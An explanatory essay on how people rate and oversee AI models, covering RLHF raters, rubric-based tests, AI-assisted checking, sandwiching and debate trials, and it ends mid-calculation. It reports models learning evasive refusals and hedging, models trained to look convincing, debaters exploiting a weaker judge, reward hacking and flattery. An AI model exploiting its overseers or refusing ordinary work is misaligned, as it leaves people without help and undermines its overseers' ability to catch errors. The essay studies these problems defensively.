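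The first raters needed no expertise. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of a task and showed them pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractors only had to see which clip looked better, and didn't need to be able to control a robot with many joints. They usually chose within three to five seconds, and an experiment took between half an hour and five hours of their time. The researchers allowed for carelessness by assuming that people answered at random 10 percent of the time.

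Text was harder to judge. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers hired raters through the data company Scale AI and sent them instructions with about 100 example comparisons. The researchers agreed with these raters only 38 percent of the time on which text had the right sentiment and 46 percent of the time on which summary was best, when random guessing would have given 25 percent. They also warned against letting the same raters judge the finished model, because high ratings would show that the model had learned to please those raters, which may not be the same as doing the task well.

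For InstructGPT, OpenAI chose its raters more carefully. Candidates had to flag sensitive passages and rank answers, and the researchers looked for about 75 percent agreement with their own choices. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. Someone who often disagreed with the researchers was therefore unlikely to get the job, so the researchers' judgment entered the model through the choice of raters as well as through the instructions. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, developers typically screen raters by how well they agree with each other and with experts.

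The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. A second group, hired through the same companies without screening, agreed 77.3 percent of the time and liked InstructGPT about as much. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of the raters and tested them on the rest. These models predicted 69.6 percent of the remaining raters' choices, compared with 72.4 percent for the raters they were trained on. So it hardly mattered which of these people supplied the data, though it might have mattered more if OpenAI had drawn them from a wider population. Of the nineteen raters who answered a survey about themselves, most were under 35 and came from Southeast Asia, Bangladesh or the United States, and none had a doctorate.

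The instructions given to raters seem to have mattered a lot. InstructGPT often gave hedged answers to simple questions. Its answer to what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin was that nobody could predict this accurately. The researchers suspect this hedging came from their instruction to reward humility about what one knows. They had also told raters to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the finished model.

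Even so, the raters' choices had a large effect. Raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

### Principles that an AI applies

Raters can also train unwanted behavior into a model. At Anthropic, raters rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. This would have been hard to predict by reading tens of thousands of individual choices. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the human choices about harm with about ten written principles.

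The model first answered a harmful request, criticized its answer using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. The researchers trained the model on the rewritten answers. They then had it produce pairs of answers, and an AI picked the one that better followed a principle. They trained a reward model on these AI choices and on human choices about which answers were helpful. Raters preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human choices about harm.

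This greatly reduced the number of human judgments but made each remaining one more important. Bai and colleagues chose the principles in what they called a "fairly ad hoc" way, and said that a larger set of stakeholders should revise them. They also still relied on raters, because the model they started from had learned to be helpful from raters' choices.

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They concluded that both general and specific principles are useful. A short principle is easier for people to read and agree on but leaves more for the AI to interpret.

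### Professionals as raters in 2025 and 2026

AI companies still need people, even with AI judges. A financial analysis or an advertisement can't be tested automatically, the way a program can be tested by running it. AI companies have therefore spent billions of dollars to have professionals write down what good work looks like, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them". These written criteria, or rubrics, let an AI grade answers that no professional has seen.

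HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, uses rubrics from 262 physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion in 22.5 percent of the cases that several of them graded. Their agreement was better than chance, but not hugely so. They marked criteria as met 77 percent of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree in about 35 percent of cases.

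Choosing different physicians would probably have made little difference. Differences in physicians' strictness accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in their grades, and removing the seven most unusual graders' votes had almost no effect. Physicians mostly agreed on very good and very bad answers and split on those in between. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a question lacked context or was ambiguous, but genuine medical uncertainty had no clear effect. Writing better cases might therefore help more than recruiting more eminent physicians, though even missing context accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

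*GDPval*, another OpenAI test, covers 1,320 work tasks in 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) accepted fewer than a tenth of the professionals who applied to write the tasks. Those chosen had 14 years' experience on average and had passed an interview, a background check and a quiz. Other professionals then compared the models' work with human work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, at least 700 times as long as the contractors of 2017 spent on a pair of clips. These judges agreed with one another 71 percent of the time, counting a tie as half. This is close to the InstructGPT raters' figure, but the two are hard to compare because judging a legal brief involves many more considerations than judging a chatbot's short reply.

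Both tests evaluate models, though the same kinds of rubrics and comparisons can also train them. They also show how widely a few experts' judgments can be applied. An automated grader for GDPval agreed with the professionals 66 percent of the time, and somewhat less often when it judged the work of OpenAI's own stronger models. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reused HealthBench's rubrics to have an OpenAI model check 3,474 of Google's AI-written medical summaries against 41,180 criteria. But *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) points out that while specific criteria give more consistent grades than general ones, they catch an error only if somebody thought to write a criterion for it.

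### Pay, insecurity and raters who use AI

Recruiters find these professionals partly among people whose jobs have become less secure. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with a full-time job elsewhere and recent graduates with advanced degrees. One of them, whom 凤凰网 calls Katya, had lost her work in content marketing to AI. An AI interviewed her for Mercor, a company that says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. On her first project, hundreds of people wrote sample questions, ideal answers and detailed rubrics. She enjoyed it and thought the pay was good, but the project stopped two days after she joined, and Mercor canceled it a few days later. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening. The introductory meeting was 45 minutes after she signed, and she worked until she had to sleep.

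Advertised pay varies widely. On December 4, 2026, the median advertised rate for work in law, medicine and finance was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which covers roles open to US residents. The job board groups the three professions together, so the companies may be advertising for different work, and advertised rates don't show how many hours a person gets. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union and an advocacy group, lists low wages, unpaid training, time pressure and unclear standards among American data workers' complaints. Unclear standards also cause problems for developers, because raters who don't know what counts as a good answer will each decide for themselves.

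Raters in a hurry can use AI to do their work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that contractors on OpenAI projects have lost their jobs for doing so. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, certain punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and are not allowed to use even Grammarly or automatic translation themselves. Mercor told Cox that it removes anyone it catches, but it is unclear how many raters it misses. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a finding that 34 percent of participants on Prolific, the site where Noy and Zhang recruited their writers, admitted using language models for open-ended questions. Most of them were presumably answering surveys rather than training AI, but raters face a similar temptation.

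If many raters consult the same chatbot, they come close to the last row of the illustration. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 people labeled texts on subjective questions, some of them with an AI's suggestions. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they made them more confident and moved their labels toward the AI's. An AI model then scored much better when the researchers judged it against those labels. Because the questions were subjective, the experiment can't show that the labels became worse, only that they became less independent. A company using such labels might think people had confirmed its model's judgment when they had mostly repeated it.

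Deliberate sabotage is probably less dangerous. One contractor told Cox about picking answers at random or deliberately choosing the worst one, but doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of raters. The illustration supports that doubt, since the correct answer's lead would fall only from 0.66 to 0.63 if one rater in a hundred always chose the wrong answer.

Banning raters from using AI protects their independence, but it also prevents good AI help from making weak raters more accurate, as in the second row. Researchers have tested AI critics and debates between AIs as ways to provide that help.

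### One customer or every user

A support agent who misjudges a problem affects one customer, but raters' mistakes can affect everyone who uses the model. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about their health, according to Borgohain and Mariathas. The agent's customer can also complain, while raters rarely learn what happens after they rate an answer. The InstructGPT raters could not see where a customer would use an answer, so they had to guess what the customer wanted.

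A single rater still has little influence. Each of InstructGPT's 40 raters supplied perhaps 2 or 3 percent of the comparisons, and their individual mistakes partly canceled out. A mistake in the instructions or in a written principle doesn't cancel out, because it pushes every judgment in the same direction. The few people who write the instructions and principles therefore have the most influence, and in both projects they were the developers' own researchers.

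Developers can learn from users' conversations after release, but raters judge those conversations too. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, revealed that contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, some containing sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models. Among other things, they check that ChatGPT doesn't flatter users too much.

### Whose preferences should count

In the illustration one answer was correct and raters only had to recognize it, but many real questions have no correct answer. Suppose 70 percent of raters want an AI to be gentle with a frightened patient and 30 percent want it to be frank. A single reward model will make the AI gentle with everyone. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that when a text especially affects a minority, developers may want to give more weight to raters from that group.

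Experts can judge questions that most people can't, such as whether a drug dose is safe. Even a large majority can be wrong about that. But much of what experts decide for AI developers is not a matter of expertise. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort HealthBench's shared criteria. The models classified about 70 percent as concerning how a model should behave when it answers, rather than facts or procedures, though they agreed only moderately on which ones. Doctors don't learn in medical training how much risk a patient should accept, or how bluntly to describe it.

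Users have a good claim to judge an AI system's answers because they know what they are trying to do and are affected by the result. But people can like an answer that is bad for them, and a product that follows their choices too closely may end up flattering them. "Users" can also mean different people. OpenAI's customers in 2022 were mostly businesses and developers building products for others, and as Ouyang and colleagues note, such a customer may want people to spend as much time as possible on its platform even when those people don't want to. OpenAI had also started its waiting list with its own employees, which tilted the first group of customers toward people the employees knew.

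Advocates of a representative public reply that AI affects people who never use it, and that a few companies have no right to choose values for everyone. *RLHF Deciphered* cites evidence that language models reflect Western views more than others. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) argues that the public should help write the principles that AI systems follow. Written principles make public involvement more practical, since a citizen can read and dispute ten sentences but not 33,000 rankings. Two objections are that most people know little about the subject, and that a representative majority can still ignore a minority.

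Ouyang and colleagues thought it impossible to train one system that suits everyone, and did not claim that their raters, their customers or they themselves were the right people to ask. They suggested models that different groups could adapt to their own values. This works for tone and style, where one person's choice has little effect on anyone else, but less well when a user wants help with something that could harm others, because those people need a say too.

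Many questions can't be left to experts, users or the public alone, though it seems sensible to let experts settle the facts, let users choose the style, and give the public a say where one person's request affects others. How readily an AI should send people to an emergency room depends on medical facts, on how much worry a person will accept to be safe, and on how crowded the hospitals are. HealthBench's physicians disagreed in about 26 percent of the cases on emergency referrals, more than in most other categories. The public would need to hear from doctors before deciding such a rule, and would have to decide it in some detail, because a vote for "do what's best for humanity" would leave the AI to work out who should go to the hospital.

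## Whether AI help lets weaker judges oversee stronger systems: experiments since 2021

AI systems produce some work that the people checking it cannot fully judge, such as a huge program or a long proof. Raters reward whatever looks right to them, so the reward model trained on their ratings learns their mistakes. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight, and they have tested giving the overseer AI help as one remedy. If it works, someone who could not find the fault in a program alone might judge the program about as well as an expert would. But the helper is often the same kind of model as the one that did the work, so it may make the same mistakes.

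The remedy is also hard to test. If nobody knows whether the AI's answer is right, nobody can tell whether the overseer judged it correctly. Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this in 2021, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts then mark the results. The method is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training would try to get GPT-3 to give only sound medical advice, without consulting doctors or medical books. They would be in the same position as people overseeing an AI that no expert can check, except that here experts could count their mistakes.

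### Exam questions and a five-minute limit

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version at Anthropic. They hired ten people through the data company Surge AI and gave five of them multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other five answered questions about short stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Participants answered 100 questions while chatting with a language model that made frequent mistakes, and another 100 without it.

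| Share of answers correct | Exam questions | Timed stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model did better than the model alone, so they weren't just copying its answers. They learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic. Some asked about each possible answer in a fresh conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself, and those working on the stories asked for quotations they could look up.

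With the model's help, individuals closed more than half of the gap between their unaided scores and the expert figures. The expert figures are for people working without the model, so the results don't show that the gap between novices and experts would shrink by half if both had it. The expert figures are also rough, because the exam figure is a guess at what a committee of specialists would score and the expert readers of the stories had no time limit.

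The model also made people more confident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54 to 80 percent while their accuracy rose from 57 to 75 percent, so they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. When their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99 percent, it was right only 81 percent of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw participants who knew too little about the subject to object accept false claims that sounded plausible. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which let them find out which ways of questioning the model worked, but someone overseeing a system that nobody can check would not get that feedback.

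Leading models now answer such exam questions about as well as the experts were expected to, so their ability no longer falls between that of non-experts and experts. Later trials have therefore mostly had to use facts few people know or sentences an AI has just written.

### Critics that find faults and invent them

An overseer who doesn't know what to ask may do better with a model that looks for faults unprompted. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model write critiques to help people evaluate answers. Bowman and colleagues cite this work as early evidence that such help is useful. In 2024, OpenAI applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a model that points out bugs.

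According to Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) in *Human-AI Complementarity*, CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. An AI critic that lists more possible problems catches more real ones but also invents more, and someone then has to sort them. Jain and colleagues mention this trade-off as one reason a person and an AI together may be harder to fool than either alone. However, an overseer needs some skill to recognize an invented bug, and one who lacks it may reject a correct program.

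CriticGPT is outdated, since current models write and review code far better than any model available in 2024. A better critic helps the overseer find more bugs, but it also makes it harder for the overseer to add anything. An overseer who only passes on the critic's findings has left the oversight to the critic.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, looked for a part of overseeing AI where people still add something. They took 1,918 sentences from answers Google's Gemini models had given users and asked people recruited through Prolific whether each was accurate. They also trained an AI checker that broke a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, and output its reasoning and a verdict.

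The checker was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 75.1 percent for individual raters and 80.6 percent for the majority vote of several raters. But the majority vote was more accurate on the sentences where the checker was least confident. The researchers measured the checker's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and seeing how many runs agreed. On the 280 sentences where no more than 62 percent of the runs agreed, the majority vote was right 71.3 percent of the time and the checker 60.5 percent. Leaving these sentences to people and the rest to the checker raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3 percent. The true gain may be a little smaller, because the researchers chose the 62 percent cutoff on the same sentences they used to measure the gain.

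They then tested whether the checker could help people judge the sentences it was bad at. Nine groups of raters each saw a different selection of its output, and a tenth saw none. Only showing the search results and quotations, without any reasoning or verdict, clearly raised average accuracy. When the checker's verdict was right, raters with this evidence judged 79.3 percent of sentences correctly, compared with 71.3 percent among raters without help. When its verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0 percent, compared with 61.5 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

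When the checker was right, raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict did even better, scoring about 86 percent. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help, even though they had read several warnings that the checker could be mistaken. Over the whole set, the gains and losses roughly canceled out. In the checking formula, a verdict makes people accept more of the right answers but detect fewer of the wrong ones. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same danger, that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer may always defer to it.

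In a further round, raters with the evidence handled the difficult sentences and the checker handled the rest. Together they reached 91.3 percent accuracy, higher than the checker or the raters achieved alone. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because many of these raters had taken part in earlier rounds.

Evidence of this kind may also help with legal work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that supplied citations to people reviewing default judgments, which a court can grant when a defendant doesn't respond. Reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate with the assistant and took 24 to 34 percent less time. Correct rejections rose by 33 percentage points for one class of major errors, so reviewers weren't just agreeing faster.

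### Two AIs before a judge

Quotations help only if the overseer can tell what follows from them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers while a person or a weaker AI decides who is right. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. A judge who would not have found the flaw in an argument might still recognize it once the other debater points it out. Researchers usually compare debate with a setup in which the judge can question a single AI adviser, which argues for the wrong answer half the time.

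Early trials of debate had mixed results, as summarized in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about the same kind of timed stories that Bowman and colleagues used. Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Akbir Khan and colleagues used the same arrangement in 2024 and found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. But when Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tried debates without a hidden text, judges did not consistently do better than when they answered alone.

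Much of the early success may therefore have come from the debaters quoting a text the judge couldn't otherwise see. A real overseer often has the whole text or program and still can't tell whether it is right.

In the newest trial with human judges, Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic passenger aircraft, instead of hiding information from the judges. They wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each development. About half of the 507 participants began with a false general belief, for instance that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Each participant chose between two statements, and some then read a debate in which two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each took three turns of at most 100 words. Then they chose again.

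Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent among those who questioned a single adviser. The rise is statistically significant, but luck may have exaggerated it. The debate group started well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, while every other group started at about 50, so regression to the mean would probably have raised the debate group's score even without a debate. With only about a hundred people per group, the final score of 57.6 percent is also not clearly better than guessing.

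Two other groups in the trial make the result more believable. Both read the same sort of debate, then discussed it, one with other people and one with two AI models. The debate alone raised one group's accuracy from 52 to 63 percent and the other's from 50 to 54 percent. Neither rise is statistically significant by itself, but all three groups improved, so debate probably helped, by about ten points. The discussions afterward added almost nothing. Voting did better than discussion. When the researchers combined several people's judgments after the debate, giving more weight to confident ones, the combined answers were right 65.3 percent of the time, compared with 45.8 percent before the debate.

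Even that accuracy would be poor for training an AI, because a third of the answers it learned from would be wrong. Developers could keep only the judgments people were very confident about. Among people who were at least 85 percent sure after the debate, three-quarters were right, but fewer than three in ten people were that sure.

Jain and colleagues tried a simple version of debate on the difficult sentences. Their raters saw two complete reports, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't, and did about as well as raters without help. This was twice as much text as any other group saw, so many raters may have ignored it. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the limit of 100 words per turn may have mattered as much as the debate format.

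Developers would like to use AI models as judges too, since people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues tested several that were weaker than the debaters. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, which is no better than guessing. A judge apparently needs a minimum level of ability to benefit from debate.

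### When the model learns what convinces people

The advisers and debaters in these trials had not learned from their judges, whereas in training they would. If raters reward answers that look right, a wrong answer that looks right gets the same reward as a correct one, and training makes both more common. Training on people's preferences can therefore make a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people who check them, even if nobody intends this and the model has no plan to deceive. Overseers can then catch a smaller share of errors even though their own skill has not changed.

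Jain and colleagues say that unreliable feedback can reward outputs such as misleading information and flattery. More raters would not solve the problem, because a model can learn to exploit any mistake that most of them make. A test with experts who know the answers could reveal the problem, provided that developers repeat the test after training and don't assume that raters who could judge last year's model can also judge this year's.

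Debate is also meant to help here, since each debater gains by exposing the other's tricks. The first training experiments have had mixed results. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training debaters in front of a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. They also cite work by Kenton and colleagues from the same year, which found that training with debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI's feedback. Reward hacking is behavior that earns a high score without doing what the developers wanted. These training experiments have largely replaced the work of 2023 and 2024, which tested whether a debate between models not trained to debate helps a judge at all.

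### Which judges gain

Most of these results are averages, and an average gain can come from weak judges, strong judges or both. The 5.3-point gain among reviewers of default judgments, for example, does not show that weaker reviewers caught up, and neither do the average results for CriticGPT or the early debates.

Bowman and colleagues excluded two participants who beat the model's best score, because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. One answered 84 percent of the exam questions correctly without the model, and the other got 89 percent on the timed stories. Excluding them was reasonable for the study's purpose, but it means that the table above cannot show whether the model helped weak judges more than strong ones. As the researchers acknowledge, it also makes it harder to see cases in which help does nothing.

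The fact-checking experiments offer better evidence. By the last round, Google DeepMind's raters had practiced, and their unaided accuracy on the whole set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Showing them the evidence no longer made a measurable difference on the difficult sentences, and showing them the checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly worse. Jain and colleagues add that studies with bonus payments also hint that their assistant may not help better raters. The best support agents showed a similar pattern.

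But the comparison is between rounds, so something other than practice may have changed, such as who chose to come back. The researchers did not sort raters by skill within one round and compare the effect of help on each group. Showing that help narrows the gap would require that comparison, preferably made on new sentences to rule out regression to the mean.

Two debate trials grouped judges by their prior beliefs rather than by skill. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with either mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Debate raised the accuracy of those with mainstream views from 64.2 to 71.1 percent, while a single adviser lowered it from 63.4 to 55.9 percent. Skeptics were about equally accurate with either, though debate made them less overconfident. Debate therefore improved accuracy over a single adviser mainly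 for people who already tended to accept the scientific consensus.

Carro and colleagues found that people who were unsure before the debate gained about four percentage points more than people who were confident, but this could easily be chance. Their clearest comparison comes from AI judges. They instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either the true or the false general belief about a topic, then measured how often each kind chose the correct statement:

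| Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | True belief, before and after | False belief, before and after | Difference, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 91% to 93% | 13% to 8% | 78 to 85 points |
| Single adviser | 92% to 75% | 11% to 21% | 81 to 54 points |

Debate widened the accuracy gap between well-informed and misinformed judges, apparently because each judge picked out the arguments that fitted its belief. The single adviser narrowed the gap by a third, but average accuracy fell from 51.5 to 48 percent. The adviser argued for the wrong answer half of the time, so it talked misinformed judges out of wrong answers and well-informed judges out of correct ones. The well-informed judges lost more accuracy than the misinformed judges gained.

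These judges were following an instruction, so they may have been more stubborn than a person who happens to be mistaken. The pattern also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, debate raised accuracy from 4 to 20 percent among copies with the false belief and also helped those with the true one. Still, the single adviser's result is a reason not to measure success by a narrower gap, because the number of correct judgments is what matters for training an AI.

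### TASTE: an adviser weaker than the experts

All of these methods assume that the AI can teach the overseer something, which may not be true on some questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good AI safety research proposals from bad ones, which matters if developers want AI to do such research or help people choose between projects. Nobody can test a proposal by running it, and a bad choice may waste months.

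Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals, which experienced safety researchers scored from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each group alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and the scores differed by at least two points. Researchers from the other discussion pair agreed with these choices an estimated 77 percent of the time.

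The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance. Baig and colleagues found that nearly all the other models scored within that range, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. Both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but that skill had not clearly carried over to judging safety proposals.

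The weakness may be fairly narrow. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. When both answered the same question, it seems to have given too much weight to how closely each proposal stuck to the question.

Nobody in TASTE judged proposals with an AI's help, so the test measures how well models judge proposals, not how their advice affects people. If both copied Fable 5, someone who knew nothing about the subject would rise from 50 to 60 percent, and a researcher would fall from 77 to 60. That would close the gap between them but waste the researcher's knowledge. A researcher who used the model's advice only when it gave a good reason might lose nothing, but the fact-checking results suggest that this is hard to do after seeing the model's verdict.

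TASTE also shows a limit of sandwiching, which needs experts who know the right answer. Before the discussions, the safety researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion and keeping only the confident judgments raised this to 68 percent, and dropping the close calls raised it to 77. The remaining comparisons are the easier ones, and even their correct answers are only what some researchers preferred, since nobody has carried out the projects to see which were worth doing. On the harder comparisons, a trial could not show whether AI help had improved an overseer's judgment or only changed it.

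## Choosing and training the people who oversee AI

A company can at least test its overseers on questions where experts can determine the right answer. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's raters partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers. Screening for agreement doesn't identify people who notice what the researchers miss.

Some studies are directly relevant to choosing overseers because their participants checked AI output that the researchers knew to be wrong. Most participants were doctors, teachers or online recruits, and hardly any oversaw an advanced AI system. Many more studies measure how much people gain from using AI in their own work. Those gains are a weaker guide to choosing overseers, because the biggest gains often go to people whose work was weakest to begin with. An employer needs the person whose final decisions are most reliable, and that person may have gained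 very little from using AI.

### What predicts good judgment with AI

Subject knowledge has the best direct evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

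| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap in accuracy between the most and least experienced groups was less than three percentage points when the AI's suggestions were right, but 26 points when they were wrong. A test that used only correct AI output would therefore have missed nearly all of the difference. Experience still offered limited protection, since even the best group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

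A smaller study with nine readers, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found a similar pattern. When the AI marked harmless spots on brain scans as aneurysms, the share that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 percent, while the share among very experienced readers stayed at 63 percent.

Experts can also trust an AI too little. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested decisions about tutoring and found that novices followed the AI more often than experts did. As a result, novices were more accurate overall but made more errors when the AI was wrong, while experts sometimes rejected correct suggestions. Novices who simply follow an accurate AI can therefore outscore experts, but they add nothing as overseers because they don't catch its errors.

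Some of the early optimism about overseeing AI may also have come from people knowing things the AI didn't. Bowman and colleagues had found that people chatting with a flawed model beat both the model and people working alone, and suggested that careful questioning had helped. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed those data and found that on the exam questions, people who sent the model more than one message were less likely to answer correctly. They suggest that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise copied the model. People may have sent more messages on harder questions, so this does not prove that questioning was useless. But if Recchia, Mangat and colleagues are right, the advantage that Bowman and colleagues found will shrink as models learn what their overseers know.

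Subject experts do not always understand what an AI has made for them. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 8 experts and 12 novices used AI to build a data analysis. On average, the experts understood the result more than twice as well as the novices, but three of the eight could not answer a basic question about what the dataset contained.

The ability to work with AI seems to be partly separate from the ability to work alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analyzed how 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in math, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. People alone were right 55.5 percent of the time. GPT-4o raised their accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points and Llama by 16, although Llama alone was right only 39 percent of the time.

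The researchers say that AI reduced the variance in people's ability by 59 percent, which means the standard deviation fell by about 35 percent. The correlation between people's ability alone and their ability with AI was only 0.34, so many of the best solo performers would no longer rank at the top when everyone has AI. The true correlation may be higher, because most people answered only about three questions alone. Among those who answered six, it was 0.64.

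People whose prompts accounted for what information the AI had and what it still needed also did better when working with it, but not clearly better when working alone. Riedl and Weidmann connect this to theory of mind, the ability to reason about what someone else knows. But they used language models to score the prompts for theory of mind, and a clear prompt can get a good answer even if its writer wasn't reasoning this way. It is too early for employers to select people on this basis.

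Their reanalysis of an older experiment is more relevant to overseers. Some of its 1,621 participants worked alone, while the others got a fixed AI recommendation and an explanation but could not ask the AI anything. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. On some tasks, people differed almost as much in how readily they deferred to the AI as in how well they judged the questions. Someone who defers easily will do very well in a test with an accurate AI but badly if the AI is inaccurate.

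Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, tested whether skill at questioning an AI and verifying its answers predicts who gains from using it. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University to study how language models work for at least three hours a day over three days. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others could use anything except language models. On the final exam, the ChatGPT users earned 56 percent of the points and the others 48 percent. Students who were better at writing precise prompts, filtering and checking the answers, and refining their requests tended to gain more from ChatGPT. The researchers call this ability AI interaction competence. Neither college grades nor earlier knowledge of the subject predicted who gained more. Students who knew little about the subject gained a lot only if they had AI interaction competence.

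The paper is unclear about how it measured this competence, first listing it among the things students rated themselves on, then describing it as inferred from their behavior and never self-assessed. Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and nine dropped out of the group with it, so those who finished may not be comparable. Because the exam tested what students had learned about language models, we can only infer that people who check answers while studying would also check them as overseers, though this seems likely.

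Accurate self-assessment also predicts who benefits from AI. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 732 people judged ages from photographs. Those whose confidence was one standard deviation better calibrated gained 20 percent more from the AI than others of equal ability. Less able people also tended to be worse calibrated. The researchers calculate that if everyone had been perfectly calibrated, AI would have narrowed the performance gap, measured as a ratio, by nearly twice as much. They did not train anyone to be better calibrated, so the study doesn't show whether an employer could achieve this.

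Martin found that radiologists' unaided accuracy did not significantly predict who gained from AI. It clearly predicted this only when he compared radiologists with similar calibration. Employers should probably test calibration both with and without AI, because using AI can change it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI help raised people's scores by about three points, but they overestimated their scores by about four points.

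### Two candidates for one job

The checking formula shows why a good unaided score is not enough. Suppose candidate A is right 85 percent of the time alone and catches 30 percent of an AI's errors, while candidate B is right 75 percent of the time and catches 70 percent. Both accept 95 percent of the AI's right answers. If the AI is right 60 percent of the time, A's final accuracy is

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.70

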